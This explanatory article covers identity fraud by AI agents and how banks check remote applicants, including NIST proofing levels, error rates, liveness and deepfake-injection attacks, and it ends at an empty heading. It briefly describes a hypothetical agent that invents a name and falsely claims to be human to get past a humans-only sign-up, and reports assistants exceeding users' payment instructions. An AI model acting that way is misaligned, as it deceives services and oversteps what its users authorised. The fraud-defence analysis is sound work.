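# Identity fraud by AI agents: impersonating real people to obtain accounts, bank access and contributor status

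## What is identity fraud by an AI agent?

Jennah Haque, a reporter at Bloomberg, received a welcome package from a medical training college in Tampa, Florida, that she had never applied to. Someone had filed 13 college applications in her name and requested financial aid that could have released more than $50,000 in student loans. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation*, which summarises her investigation, the name, date of birth, address and social security number on the forms were correct, and only the high school was wrong.

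Identity fraud is the use of a false or borrowed identity to obtain something one could not obtain under one's own. Haque encountered impersonation, which is presenting oneself as a particular real person without that person's consent. AI's role in the case is harder to establish. A financial aid employee told Haque that so many applications in so short a time would be nearly impossible without AI. That is a reasonable inference from the volume, but it doesn't prove that AI was used or show what it did. A person may have used a chatbot to fill in forms faster, or may have handed the whole job to an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a browser, email or a code repository, and it carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

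### Why an agent needs someone's identity

An AI agent can fill in a bank's application form but cannot be the applicant, because software has no legal personality. In FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*, a bank's customer is the person who opens the account. Under US bank rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a "person" is an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust or one of several other kinds of organisation. The list ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

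An AI agent can't become a bank customer through the exception for groups that are not legal persons, such as civic clubs. An individual may open an account on behalf of such a group, but that individual is then the customer. Even if the rule were stretched to cover software, the customer would still have to be a human.

Agents also face practical obstacles at banks, which are legally required to identify their customers, verify them and keep monitoring them (known as "know your customer", or KYC). FinTech Weekly (2026) points out that an agent cannot hold a passport, sign a legal agreement or appear in person. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, concluded in March 2026 that agents would pay with crypto wallets instead, since anyone can create one without an identity check. FinTech Weekly also notes that Coinbase had launched wallets for agents a month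 earlier, so Armstrong had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Some companies advertise services that let an AI agent open a bank account on a company's behalf. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* describes Meow, a San Francisco start-up that claims an agent using its service can form a company, apply for a business account and complete the KYC checks, all from one typed instruction. Even if the service works as advertised, the account belongs to the company, which is a person in law, and by default the agent cannot move money on its own.

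Other services' contracts allow only people to sign up. On GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, a human must create each account. An older copy of GitHub's terms bars bots from registering accounts, though a human may set up a "machine account" and accept the terms on its behalf. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of such documents, found that the terms of May 2026 still banned registration by bots. GitHub requires much less than a bank, which wants to know which human is applying. A real name is optional for an ordinary free GitHub account.

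An agent that reaches such a form mid-task can stop, or it can act openly on a person's behalf if the service allows it. To continue any other way, it must use someone else's identity or invent one.

### Opening an account, logging in, paying a bill

People use the phrase "checking who someone is" for three different things. Suppose Ana opens a bank account from home. She types in her name, date of birth and address and photographs her driving licence. The bank has to find out whether the details and the licence are genuine and belong to a real person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this validation. The bank also has to find out whether the applicant is that person, perhaps by comparing her face with the photograph on the licence. NIST calls this verification. Both are part of identity proofing, which means establishing, usually once, that an applicant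 is the real person they claim to be. These terms come from NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines that NIST (2025) finalised in July of that year.

When Ana logs in a month later, she proves that she still controls something the bank linked to her account when she opened it, such as a password or a key on her phone. The bank does not ask for the licence again. Authentication means establishing, at each visit, that the user is the person the bank enrolled earlier.

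Authentication carries forward any mistake the bank made in proofing. If an impostor had opened the account, the impostor would log in without trouble every month and the real Ana would be rejected. Something very similar happened to the journalist Isaías Alvarado when he tried to enrol at a community college in Los Angeles. In *Soy un universitario en Estados Unidos pero no lo sabía*, Alvarado (2026) recounts that a student profile with all his personal information already existed, and that the password recovery link went to an email address only the impostor could open. He sent the college photographs of his passport and driving licence, but after three months he was still trying to convince its staff of his identity.

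Now Ana asks an AI assistant to pay an electricity bill of $80. This is a question of authorisation, meaning what a user, or an agent acting for that user, may do. Ana has given the assistant permission to make one payment. But if it simply logs in with her password, the bank sees only Ana, and her $80 limit is recorded only in her conversation with the assistant. The bank has no evidence of delegation, which is a verifiable grant of limited authority from a person to an agent. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the law firm Fenwick, lists proving that a user authorised a particular payment among the problems that today's payment systems are poorly suited to solve. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* makes the broader point that identity checks, fraud models and liability rules are all based on the assumption that the payer is human.

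Suppose the assistant pays $800, or pays the wrong company. Proofing and authentication have both worked, but the payment is still wrong. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* (2026) reports that some automated assistants appear to be exceeding their users' instructions. Under the definition above, Ana's case is not impersonation, because she agreed to the use of her login. The bank may also have a complaint, since it took the agent for Ana, but that complaint is about access and liability.

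Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a Moscow legal academic, makes a similar distinction in *ИИ-агенты могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их ведома, предупредил юрист*, a report by the Russian radio station Радио 1 on agents that register accounts in other people's names. He argues that automation is not in itself unlawful, and that a service ought to assess the risk of an offence and whether an action reflects the user's will. That seems right as a principle, but the bank has no good way to tell what Ana wants.

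Standards bodies have only begun to address this problem. NIST's identity guidelines apply to natural persons, which it defines as human beings, "not synthetic or artificial". In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an access system could distinguish agents from humans and link each agent to the user it acts for. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. But the proposed project would cover only agents inside an organisation and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, including unknown agents at a bank's public sign-up page.

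### Where a false identity comes from

An impostor can use a real person's details without consent, take over a real person's existing account, invent an identity, or use one that its owner lends or sells. Different checks apply to each method.

Stolen details are the obvious source, as in Haque's case. Fortune (2025) reports that a woman named Brady discovered that somebody else had received a loan of more than $9,000 in her name for coursework at a California college. Stolen details tend to pass validation because they are true. Verification is the main obstacle, because the impostor has Brady's date of birth but not her face. A service that only compares data with other data lacks that obstacle.

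Account takeover means gaining control of an account that a real person already holds. The impostor avoids proofing, because the owner has already passed it, but must get through authentication or the procedure for customers who have lost their passwords. Help Net Security's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026), which summarises a report by the credit bureau TransUnion, gives the typical example of a message that seems to come from the customer's bank and asks for a one-time passcode. In the first half of 2026, 81% of the suspected digital fraud in TransUnion's network occurred at logins and financial transactions. Not all of that was necessarily takeover, since fraudsters also make transactions through accounts that were false from the start. But the figure suggests that strict checks when an account is opened leave a great deal of fraud uncovered.

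An impostor who invents an identity can build either a synthetic identity or an invented persona. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine social security number and an invented name, and matches no single living person. It may pass validation even though no such person exists, because data breaches supply authentic details to build it from. Help Net Security describes how one synthetic identity could then obtain a loan, a phone contract, a credit card and a betting account. There is no single victim who receives all the bills and can report the fraud.

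An invented persona is a fictional online character with no claim to official identity, such as a software developer with a portrait and a plausible career. Nobody checks a persona against government records. It only has to pass an email confirmation, perhaps some automated screening for bots, and then the judgement of the people who deal with it.

Finally, the owner of an identity may lend or sell it. This is hard for any identity-proofing system to detect, because the licence is genuine, the face matches, and the applicant is who they claim to be, but they won't be the one using the account. Only later monitoring is likely to catch the arrangement.

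US prosecutors describe something close to it in Operation Ghostbusters, an investigation into student aid fraud. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Operation Ghostbusters targets student aid fraud built on stolen identities*, people in the United States allegedly received aid payments in their bank accounts and forwarded the proceeds abroad. One defendant in New Jersey allegedly collected more than $1 million linked to over 300 fraudulent student accounts. IBTimes UK's *'Ghost Student' Fraudsters Use AI and Stolen IDs* reports that another defendant, who has pleaded not guilty, came to the authorities' attention through his roommate, whom he had allegedly tried to recruit. The alleged scheme used stolen details to apply for the money and bank accounts lent by their holders to receive it.

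### Who decides to deceive

Operation Ghostbusters is also a fair example of criminals using AI as a tool. Prosecutors allege that fraudsters used AI to complete applications and coursework so that nonexistent students appeared to be attending class. By this account, people chose the crime and moved the money, and AI saved them work. The Justice Department did not identify the AI systems, and all five defendants are presumed innocent.

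A person might instead tell an agent to commit fraud and leave it to work out the steps. The Decoder cites a description of systems in which several agents divide up the work of finding personal data, contacting banks and filling in forms. Most of the experts it names work for companies that sell fraud protection, so their account of the threat needs independent support.

Fraud can also happen when nobody wants it. For example, a developer might ask an agent to get a bug fix accepted by an open-source project. The agent finds that only humans may register, so it invents a name, falsely states that it is human and carries on. The developer asked for nothing dishonest and may never learn what the agent did.

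These cases look identical to the service that receives the form, and better identity proofing would help against all of them. Other countermeasures depend on the case. Where AI is only a tool, there is a human culprit to deter and a money trail to follow, and taking the AI away would slow the scheme without ending it. Where an agent acts on a fraudulent instruction, the model's developer can also train it to refuse, and the company that runs it can look for a user who applies for accounts under dozens of names. These measures are little help against a criminal who runs a model on private machines.

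Neither remedy does much about an agent that uses a false identity unprompted, because there is no malicious request to refuse and no guilty user to prosecute. It would help if agents stopped and asked when a form requires a person, and if they had no access to personal data that their task doesn't require. It would also help if services offered an honest route, such as GitHub's machine accounts. If a service offers no way to register as an agent, an agent can complete its task only by lying, so the sign-up process rewards deception.

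The line between instructed and unprompted fraud is not always clear. If a user tells an agent to open as many accounts as possible and doesn't ask how, it is hard to say whether the user ordered any fraud that results. A reliable record of what the user asked for and what the agent did would resolve much of the uncertainty. Booth and colleagues include tamper-proof logs of agents' actions among their open questions.

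### Money and influence

A false bank account gives an impostor money or credit, and a place to receive the proceeds of other frauds. The gain can come quickly, but a credit limit or the account balance usually caps it. The loss initially falls on the lender or the person impersonated.

In an open-source project, an impostor can gain contributor status rather than money. A person earns this status through a record of accepted changes, and it can grow into the right to alter or release the code. A newcomer starts with a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, may accept or refuse. One accepted change is worth very little to an impostor, but the right to release code is worth a great deal because the code reaches every machine whose owner installs the next version. Most of those owners have never heard of the contributor. No credit limit caps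 the harm, which depends on how widely people use the software.

The two settings also differ in what counts as a lie. Giving a bank a false name is close to fraud in itself. In open source, many honest contributors use pseudonyms, and an invented name deceives only people who rely on it. Deception there means something else, such as posing as a particular well-known developer or backing a change with a sock puppet, an extra account that one actor runs to look like an independent person. A passport check would expose some of this, but it would also exclude contributors who have good reasons for not giving their names.

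## How does a bank check who is opening an account?

When Ana applies for an account from home, her bank has to meet a legal minimum but can largely choose which technical checks to use. In the United States, a bank can meet that minimum without seeing her face.

### The legal minimum

The Customer Identification Program rule sets the US minimum. Under eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the bank must have Ana's name, date of birth, address and taxpayer identification number before it opens the account. For most individuals, that number is their social security number. A foreign applicant can give a passport number instead.

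The bank must also verify Ana's identity, but it may do so within a reasonable time after opening the account. It can rely on documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport with a photograph. It can also use what the rule calls non-documentary methods: contacting Ana, comparing her details with a credit bureau's file or a public database, checking references with another financial institution, or obtaining a financial statement. Either way, its procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

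The rule does not require a face comparison. A bank may accept Ana because her details match a credit bureau's file, but an impostor using her stolen details would match it too. A bank must have procedures for customers who never appear in person, and it must base them on its own assessment of the risks. If it kept relying on data alone after a wave of impostors, it would struggle to show that it reasonably believed it knew who its customers were. But that judgement would be about the bank's whole programme, and it would come too late for a person whose stolen details had already passed the check.

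The rule also requires the bank to have procedures for when it can't form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. These cover refusing or closing the account, reporting suspicious activity, and limiting what the customer may do while the checks continue. An impostor may therefore have a working account before the bank has finished checking.

Rules on the timing of identity checks in the European Union will become stricter on 10 July 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) begins to apply. Article 23 requires banks to verify a customer's identity, and that of any beneficial owner, before the business relationship begins. Article 22 lists the information a bank must collect, including all of a person's names, place and full date of birth, and nationalities. The duty also covers anyone who claims to act for the customer and anyone for whose benefit someone else carries out a transaction.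 This should help with borrowed identities if someone discloses the arrangement.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, is writing the detailed rules. Its draft article *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026) would make electronic identification the normal method for remote customers. The electronic identity would have to meet the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance in EU law. A bank could accept an identity document instead only if electronic identification is unavailable or the customer cannot reasonably be expected to have it.

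EBF, which represents European banks, wants its members to be able to keep their existing remote tools until the new electronic ones are fully in place. According to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*, AMLA planned to send a revised draft to the European Commission in the third quarter of 2026.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, published guidance on digital identity in 2020. FATF advises banks to work out how much confidence a digital identity system provides and then decide whether that is enough for the risk, but it doesn't prescribe a technology. It also says that remote customers aren't always high-risk, because a reliable system can reduce the risk to the ordinary level or lower.

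### From a claim to one person

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) contain such a scale and set out the requirements for identity proofing. The requirements are mainly for US federal agencies, but banks may adopt them voluntarily.

Proofing begins with resolution, in which the bank works out which person the applicant claims to be. Several women called Ana García may live in the same city, so the bank collects enough details to pick out one of them. An impostor with the correct details gets through resolution as easily as Ana does. The bank next validates the details and documents, and then verifies the applicant.

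The guidelines grade the whole process by identity assurance level (IAL). Below the lowest level, IAL1, there is no proofing, which is roughly the case for an ordinary GitHub account. At IAL1, the applicant must provide at least one piece of evidence and show some connection to it. Ana could use a phone account in her name if she can return a code that the bank sends to that number. NIST intends this level to limit automated mass enrolment, synthetic identities and the use of stolen personal data.

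NIST designed IAL2 to limit targeted attacks as well, so it requires stronger evidence. A driving licence counts as "strong", but Ana must add a second piece of evidence, such as a phone account or an account at another bank, which counts as "fair". A passport counts as "superior" if the bank can check its chip, and is then enough on its own. At IAL3, Ana can't apply from home. She must go to a site that the proofing organisation controls, deal with a trained employee in person or by video from a kiosk, and leave a biometric sample such as a facial image.

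Even at IAL2, the bank does not always check Ana's face. It can mail a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source, and Ana has up to 21 days to return the code. Temoshok and colleagues consider this a reasonable deterrent to high-volume fraud because it slows each attempt, but they warn that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter. Ana can also log in to an existing account that the guidelines accept as evidence. This shows control of the account, which an AI assistant might also have if she has given it her logins.

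NIST's guidelines forbid verifying applicants through questions about personal details, such as a previous address or the size of a loan, because the answers show only what the applicant knows. Knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence either. A bank may still use personal questions as an extra fraud signal. The US banking rule has no equivalent ban. When a bank compares Ana's details with a credit bureau's file, it has verified her under the banking rule but only validated her data under NIST's guidelines.

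### Reading a picture and reading a chip

Ana photographs her driving licence. Software checks whether the layout is right for that type of licence, looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the data in the barcode with the printed text. The guidelines require Ana to take the picture during the session, so she cannot upload an old file, and the software must look for signs that a physical card is in front of the camera. The bank also checks her details with the issuer or another credible source. In the United States, it can access state motor vehicle department records through a shared service.

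A successful check means that the picture looks like a genuine licence and that the details on it exist in official records. Software makes mistakes about pictures, and NIST limits two kinds of error:

Document false acceptance rate = forged documents accepted ÷ forged documents tested

Document false rejection rate = genuine documents rejected ÷ genuine documents tested

Suppose a laboratory tests software on 200 forged licences and 200 genuine ones. If the software accepts 20 forgeries, its false acceptance rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1. If it rejects 14 genuine licences, its false rejection rate is 14 ÷ 200, or 0.07. Temoshok and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 for both rates, so software that accepts one forgery in ten still qualifies. That limit is generous, so it is important to compare the licence with official records too. But comparing names and numbers will not reveal a licence on which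 only the photograph is false. To detect that, the bank would need the issuer's copy of the portrait.

If Ana uses her passport instead, her phone can read its chip, which holds her details, her photograph and a digital signature from the issuing state. The bank's software checks the signature with the state's public key and traces that key back to a source it already trusts. If someone has changed even one letter of the name or replaced the photograph on the chip, the check fails. The software doesn't have to assess whether a hologram looks right, and NIST's error limits for document pictures do not apply.

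A valid signature proves that the state issued this data and that nobody has altered it since. The data could still have been copied to another chip, so many passports have a further check in which the chip answers a challenge using a secret key that never leaves it. The signature also doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the guidelines require the bank to connect the passport to Ana, for instance by comparing her face with the signed photograph. If the bank checks only a picture of the passport, it must treat the passport as "strong" evidence and collect another piece of evidence for IAL2.

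### Comparing faces

Ana now takes a video or photograph of herself. Software compares her face with the portrait on her licence and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. Two rates describe its errors:

False match rate = comparisons of different people reported as a match ÷ all comparisons of different people

False non-match rate = comparisons of the same person reported as a non-match ÷ all comparisons of the same person

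Temoshok and colleagues allow a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. A system would just meet both limits if it wrongly matched 5 of 50,000 pairs of different people and failed to match 20 of 2,000 pairs of pictures of the same person.

Raising the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, because the software rejects more strangers but also more honest customers whose licence photographs are ten years old. The threshold must be the same for everyone, and performance for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. For example, if the software fails to recognise 0.6% of people overall, the rate for a particular group may not exceed 0.75%. The tests must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance.

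The false match rate of one in 10,000 is the chance that the software accepts a stranger who tries his own face against Ana's licence. Ana's sister would probably have a better chance. NIST requires that employees who compare faces by eye be trained for such cases, including relatives and twins. The rate also does not cover someone who shows the camera a picture of Ana, because the face is hers and the software should report a match.

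A bank may also search for Ana's face among all its existing customers to check whether the same person has already enrolled under another name. This can expose somebody who has built several synthetic identities around one face. Each search involves many comparisons, which makes a false match more likely. NIST allows a wrong identification in no more than 1 in 1,000 searches, and the bank may not reject an applicant because of a match until an employee has reviewed it, since the applicant might be an existing customer's twin.

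Software that only just meets NIST's limits would also reject many honest people. If 10,000 of them applied with genuine licences, the document check would reject 1,000, and the face comparison would reject 90 of the remaining 9,000. The bank would need another way to verify those 1,090 customers. Temoshok and colleagues recommend "trusted referees", trained people who can weigh other evidence when the standard process fails. Impostors who fail the automatic checks will ask for the same help, so the bank needs to check these applicants carefully too.

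### Is a living person there?

A liveness check tests whether the face in front of the camera belongs to a living person who is there at that moment. Some checks ask the applicant to move, while others only analyse the image. These checks defend against presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false face or document, such as a photograph, mask or screen.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing and reporting how well these defences work. Its basic measures are:

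Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks of one type classified as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations classified as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

Suppose testers make 150 attempts with printed photographs and 150 with masks, and the liveness check wrongly passes 3 of the photograph attempts and 15 of the mask attempts. Its APCER is 2% for photographs and 10% for masks. The standard keeps the types separate because the 6% average would hide the check's weakness against masks, which an attacker is most likely to exploit. If the same check wrongly stops 20 of 1,000 genuine users, its BPCER is 2%.

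NIST's threshold uses another measure from the standard, which takes the liveness check and the face comparison together:

Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) = impostor attacks of one type that the whole system accepts ÷ all impostor attacks of that type

An attacker in a mask has to pass the liveness check and also match Ana's face. If 15 of the 150 masks pass the liveness check but only 9 of those also match her face, IAPAR is 9 ÷ 150, or 6%. Temoshok and colleagues require a rate below 7% for remote applications, so this system would qualify, even though its liveness check alone passed one mask in ten. They set no limit for BPCER.

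The 6% success rate applies to a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a mask that fails once will often fail again. Even so, a bank that allows unlimited retries loses much of the protection measured in the laboratory.

### Images that never came from a camera

Laboratories test liveness checks by putting objects in front of a camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera by feeding false images directly into the verification software. A low APCER is therefore weak evidence that a check will stop injection attacks. A good liveness check still helps, because the injected images must also appear to show a live person, but Temoshok and colleagues state that it is not sufficient to stop every injection attack.

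They also warn that attackers increasingly combine injection with generative AI, and that every form of remote proofing, including a live video call with a bank employee, is vulnerable to some degree. The 2025 edition added controls against injected deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full Digital Identity Guidelines update since 2017*.

A bank that follows NIST's guidelines must look for signs that the images did not come from a genuine camera and examine all submitted media for signs of forgery. On video calls, employees must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. NIST also recommends, but does not require, that the bank authenticate the camera or obtain technical proof that the device is in its expected state. Checking where an image came from as well as what it shows seems right to me,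 because forgeries improve every year and one with no visible flaws may still be caught if the bank can tell that no camera recorded it.

The guidelines set no maximum error rate for detecting injected or forged media. The organisation must test its software against available forgeries, record how many it misses and, on request, give the results to the services that rely on it. Available forgeries are ones that somebody has already collected, so a good result is weak evidence that the software can detect the output of a new generator.

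CEN, a European standards body, published a technical specification for such testing, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It treats how an attacker gets false data into the system separately from the false data itself, so a laboratory can test a product against combinations of the two. A technical specification carries less weight than a full European standard. An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in draft in 2025.

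### The device and the connection

While Ana fills in the form, the bank can also examine her device and connection. It may check whether the same device has submitted forty other applications this week, whether her internet address has a history of abuse, and whether her phone number moved to a new device yesterday. These checks give the bank a reason to look more closely, but they don't establish who she is. They are most useful against bulk fraud, because each extra application adds to the pattern.

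Temoshok and colleagues require an organisation to analyse remote connections for signs of high risk, defend against automated attacks, and check that the applicant does not appear in death records. The organisation must also prevent a rejected applicant from finding out which details were wrong, since a fraudster could use that information to correct stolen data. They recommend, but do not require, device recognition and checks for recently transferred phone numbers.

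The guidelines cover forged documents, false video and automated enrolment, whatever tool produced them, and do not treat AI as a separate kind of threat. This is sensible for a bank, which usually can't tell which tool an attacker used. But a system that looks for automated behaviour may also flag an honest AI assistant that is filling in Ana's form at her request, and the form may have no place to explain this.

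### Lists, and the months afterwards

The bank also compares Ana's name with government lists. The rule in the eCFR requires it to check designated lists of known or suspected terrorists within a reasonable period after the account is opened, or earlier if another rule demands it. US sanctions law separately restricts dealings with people and organisations on sanctions lists. A clear result means the bank found no listed person under the name and details it searched. If the applicant is using Ana's identity, the bank has screened Ana rather than the applicant, which gives a person on a list a reason to apply under the name of someone who isn't.

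Once Ana's account is open, a US bank must monitor it in order to report suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep her customer information up to date, according to the eCFR. Monitoring can reveal fraud that a photo check would miss. For example, student aid for dozens of strangers arriving in one personal account, as alleged in Operation Ghostbusters, would look odd even if the account holder's licence were genuine. But the bank can only spot suspicious transactions after they begin, so some money may already be gone by then.

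The victim may be the first to notice the fraud. NIST's guidelines require a notice to be sent to a confirmed address or phone number after an applicant passes the identity check, with instructions for recipients who did not apply. The notice must reach the real person to work, so the bank should not send it only to contact details the applicant has just supplied.

### What a pass establishes

If Ana passes every check, the bank has good grounds to believe that a living person was present, that her face matched the portrait on a document, and that the document matched an official record. Each check has an error rate, or at least a known weakness, but together they connect an applicant to a record much more firmly than a correct social security number does.

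The bank still does not know why Ana wants the account. She may intend to sell access to it, or someone out of view may be telling her what to do. NIST requires employees who attend proofing sessions to be trained to recognize signs of coercion, but no employee attends an automated one. Ana could also give someone else her password the next day, even though the bank identified her correctly.

The bank also hasn't learned who filled in the form. An AI agent could have typed every answer and called Ana over only for the minute when she had to show her face to the camera. If she agreed to this, the bank's record that Ana applied is accurate. But the bank would have the same record if the agent had started the application without telling her why it needed a picture.

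## Where do remote account-opening checks fail?

Suppose an impostor applies to the bank in Ana's name. The bank runs the same checks in the same order. Whether its software detects the impostor depends on the check and on what the impostor has to work with.

### Correct data in the wrong hands

After years of data breaches, an impostor may well have every personal detail needed to fill in an account application. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that stolen personal information increases the risk of account takeovers and fraudulent credit card applications.

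Better data matching can't catch an impostor who enters correct details. The impostor may even look more reliable than Ana, who might type an old address from habit while the impostor copies the current one from a file. The bank can ask the issuer whether a name and social security number belong together. That should expose many synthetic identities, but not someone who uses Ana's real name and number.

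To stop that person, the bank has to ask for something a breach doesn't usually supply, such as Ana's face or a code sent to a phone number the bank has confirmed independently. Codes exclude some honest applicants, such as a student whose phone contract is in a parent's name. The face check relies on pictures of a document and of the applicant, and AI can now imitate both.

### Pictures of documents

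An impostor who applies online needs only a convincing picture of an identity card. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a website operator had pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 digital images of false identity documents. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the site took $1.2 million and that, according to prosecutors, buyers mainly wanted the images for identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes the images as AI-generated. The number sold shows strong demand, but not how many of the images got past a bank.

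On 13 November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, sent financial institutions an alert on deepfakes, realistic but false media made with AI (FinCEN, 2024). US banks had reported suspected deepfakes more often since 2023, particularly false identity documents, according to RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024). Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) adds that fraudsters were using generative AI as a low-cost way to open accounts for moving money. The banks reported suspected rather than confirmed cases, and some of the increase may have come from banks learning what to look for.

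FinCEN recommended multifactor authentication, live verification checks and cooperation with identity verification companies, according to FinTech Global's *FinCEN issues alert on deepfake fraud schemes targeting financial institutions* (2024). Multifactor authentication mostly protects existing accounts. It does little for Ana if the impostor opens the account and registers their own phone. The later NIST guidelines and AMLA draft are more specific about forged media and document pictures, but US banks are not required to follow NIST's guidelines, and AMLA's text was not yet final.

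Document-checking software performed badly in the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), run by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The department tested seven commercial systems on genuine documents from Maryland and California and on fakes supplied through one of its investigative laboratories. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system met the standard on both counts.

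Tuning alone would not fix all of these systems. One rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes, so its vendor could try making it stricter. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was hardly distinguishing between the two. Neither system would meet NIST's limit of 10% for each type of error.

The fakes in this test came through one laboratory and the genuine documents from two states. A bank that receives AI-generated images of licences from all fifty states could see quite different error rates, and it would have trouble finding a test for its situation. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of identity document attacks (2026), concludes that no single evaluation framework covers both physical attacks and digital forgeries.

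The best countermeasure is to rely on the issuer's data instead of judging a picture. If Ana's passport has a chip, the bank can check the issuing state's digital signature on the chip's data, which an image generator can't forge. But many people have no passport, and most US driving licences lack a comparable chip. For those customers, the bank can compare the licence with the issuer's record, ideally including the portrait.

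### False faces in front of the camera

Face comparison is the strongest part of the process. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS used 1,632 volunteers to test 16 systems that compare smartphone selfies with the portraits on identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten met all the minimum standards and five met the department's stricter goals. Some of the others had trouble even cropping the portrait out of the document.

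An accurate face comparison can still mislead the bank. If the impostor has put another face on Ana's licence and then shows the camera that same face, the software will correctly report a match, but both images came from the impostor. An impostor who leaves Ana's portrait in place has to imitate her face, which the liveness check is meant to detect.

DHS tested six active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something, and twelve passive ones, which only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping presentation attacks, but only one of the twelve passive systems did.

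The good results show that better protection is feasible. The successful passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks, wrongly stopped fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system stopped every attack in the test but wrongly stopped slightly more than the 5% of genuine users that the standard allowed. However, a bank that buys a passive system without checking its results is quite likely to get one that would have failed. DHS kept the systems anonymous in its published results, so a bank has to ask each vendor for its score.

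### Images fed in behind the camera

Even the system that stopped every presentation attack might not stop an injection attack, because injected images lack the signs of a physical fake, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen.

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, a 2025 paper on remote identity checks, explains the problem with a simple model. The bank uses two functions:

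FV(x₁, x₂) = "verified" if two pictures show the same person

LD(V) = "detected" if a sequence of images V shows a live person

The bank accepts an applicant only if they pass both face verification and liveness detection. The attacker has the victim's portrait and a generator that turns it into moving video in real time. The generated face passes face verification because it resembles the portrait, and it passes liveness detection because it can make whatever movements the check requires.

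This describes what a good enough generator could do, not how often attackers succeed, but it shows why a second check may add less security than a bank expects. If each check wrongly accepted 5% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) would pass both. If the same forgeries pass both checks, the combined rate stays near 5%.

A bank can check where the video came from. *Virtual camera detection*, a 2025 paper on video injection, looks for video supplied by software instead of a physical camera. But honest people also use such software, for example to change their background on work calls, and a detector may miss a program it has never encountered. Technical proof from the customer's device, which NIST recommends, is harder to fake, but customers with old phones or ordinary desktop computers may be unable to supply it.

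The bank can also use software that looks for deepfakes in the images themselves. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, a July 2026 paper, summarises several independent tests of such software. In one, no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media during 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks fakes above genuine items, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A loss of that size takes a nearly perfect detector close to chance. In another test, simple changes in image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

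Those fakes are about two years old, and both detectors and generators have changed since. Social media posts also differ from identity checks, in which the bank controls the camera app and can ask the applicant to move. A bank's detector could do better than these figures suggest, but the bank shouldn't assume it does. *VendorBench-100*, a 2026 benchmark that includes commercial detectors, argues for measuring performance independently instead of trusting vendors' marketing.

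According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a 2026 critique of these benchmarks, even a good score on the right kind of images would not show a bank whether attacks fail, because a benchmark measures only whether software can classify a file as real or fake. Even if the detector flags an injected video, the impostor can still get the account if the bank lets the applicant try again or overrules the warning to avoid losing a customer.

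Some evidence suggests that attacks on these checks are cheap. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) reports on a demonstration at the 2026 RSAC security conference by Eric Huber, who works on such threats at TD Bank. The article puts the cost of everything needed to defeat a bank's identity verification at under $300, and Huber's main message was that these tools are widely available and already in use. The DHS results show that some systems are much harder to fool than others, and one demonstration can't establish the article's claim that the tools would defeat whatever checks a bank relies on today.

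### What a human reviewer can see

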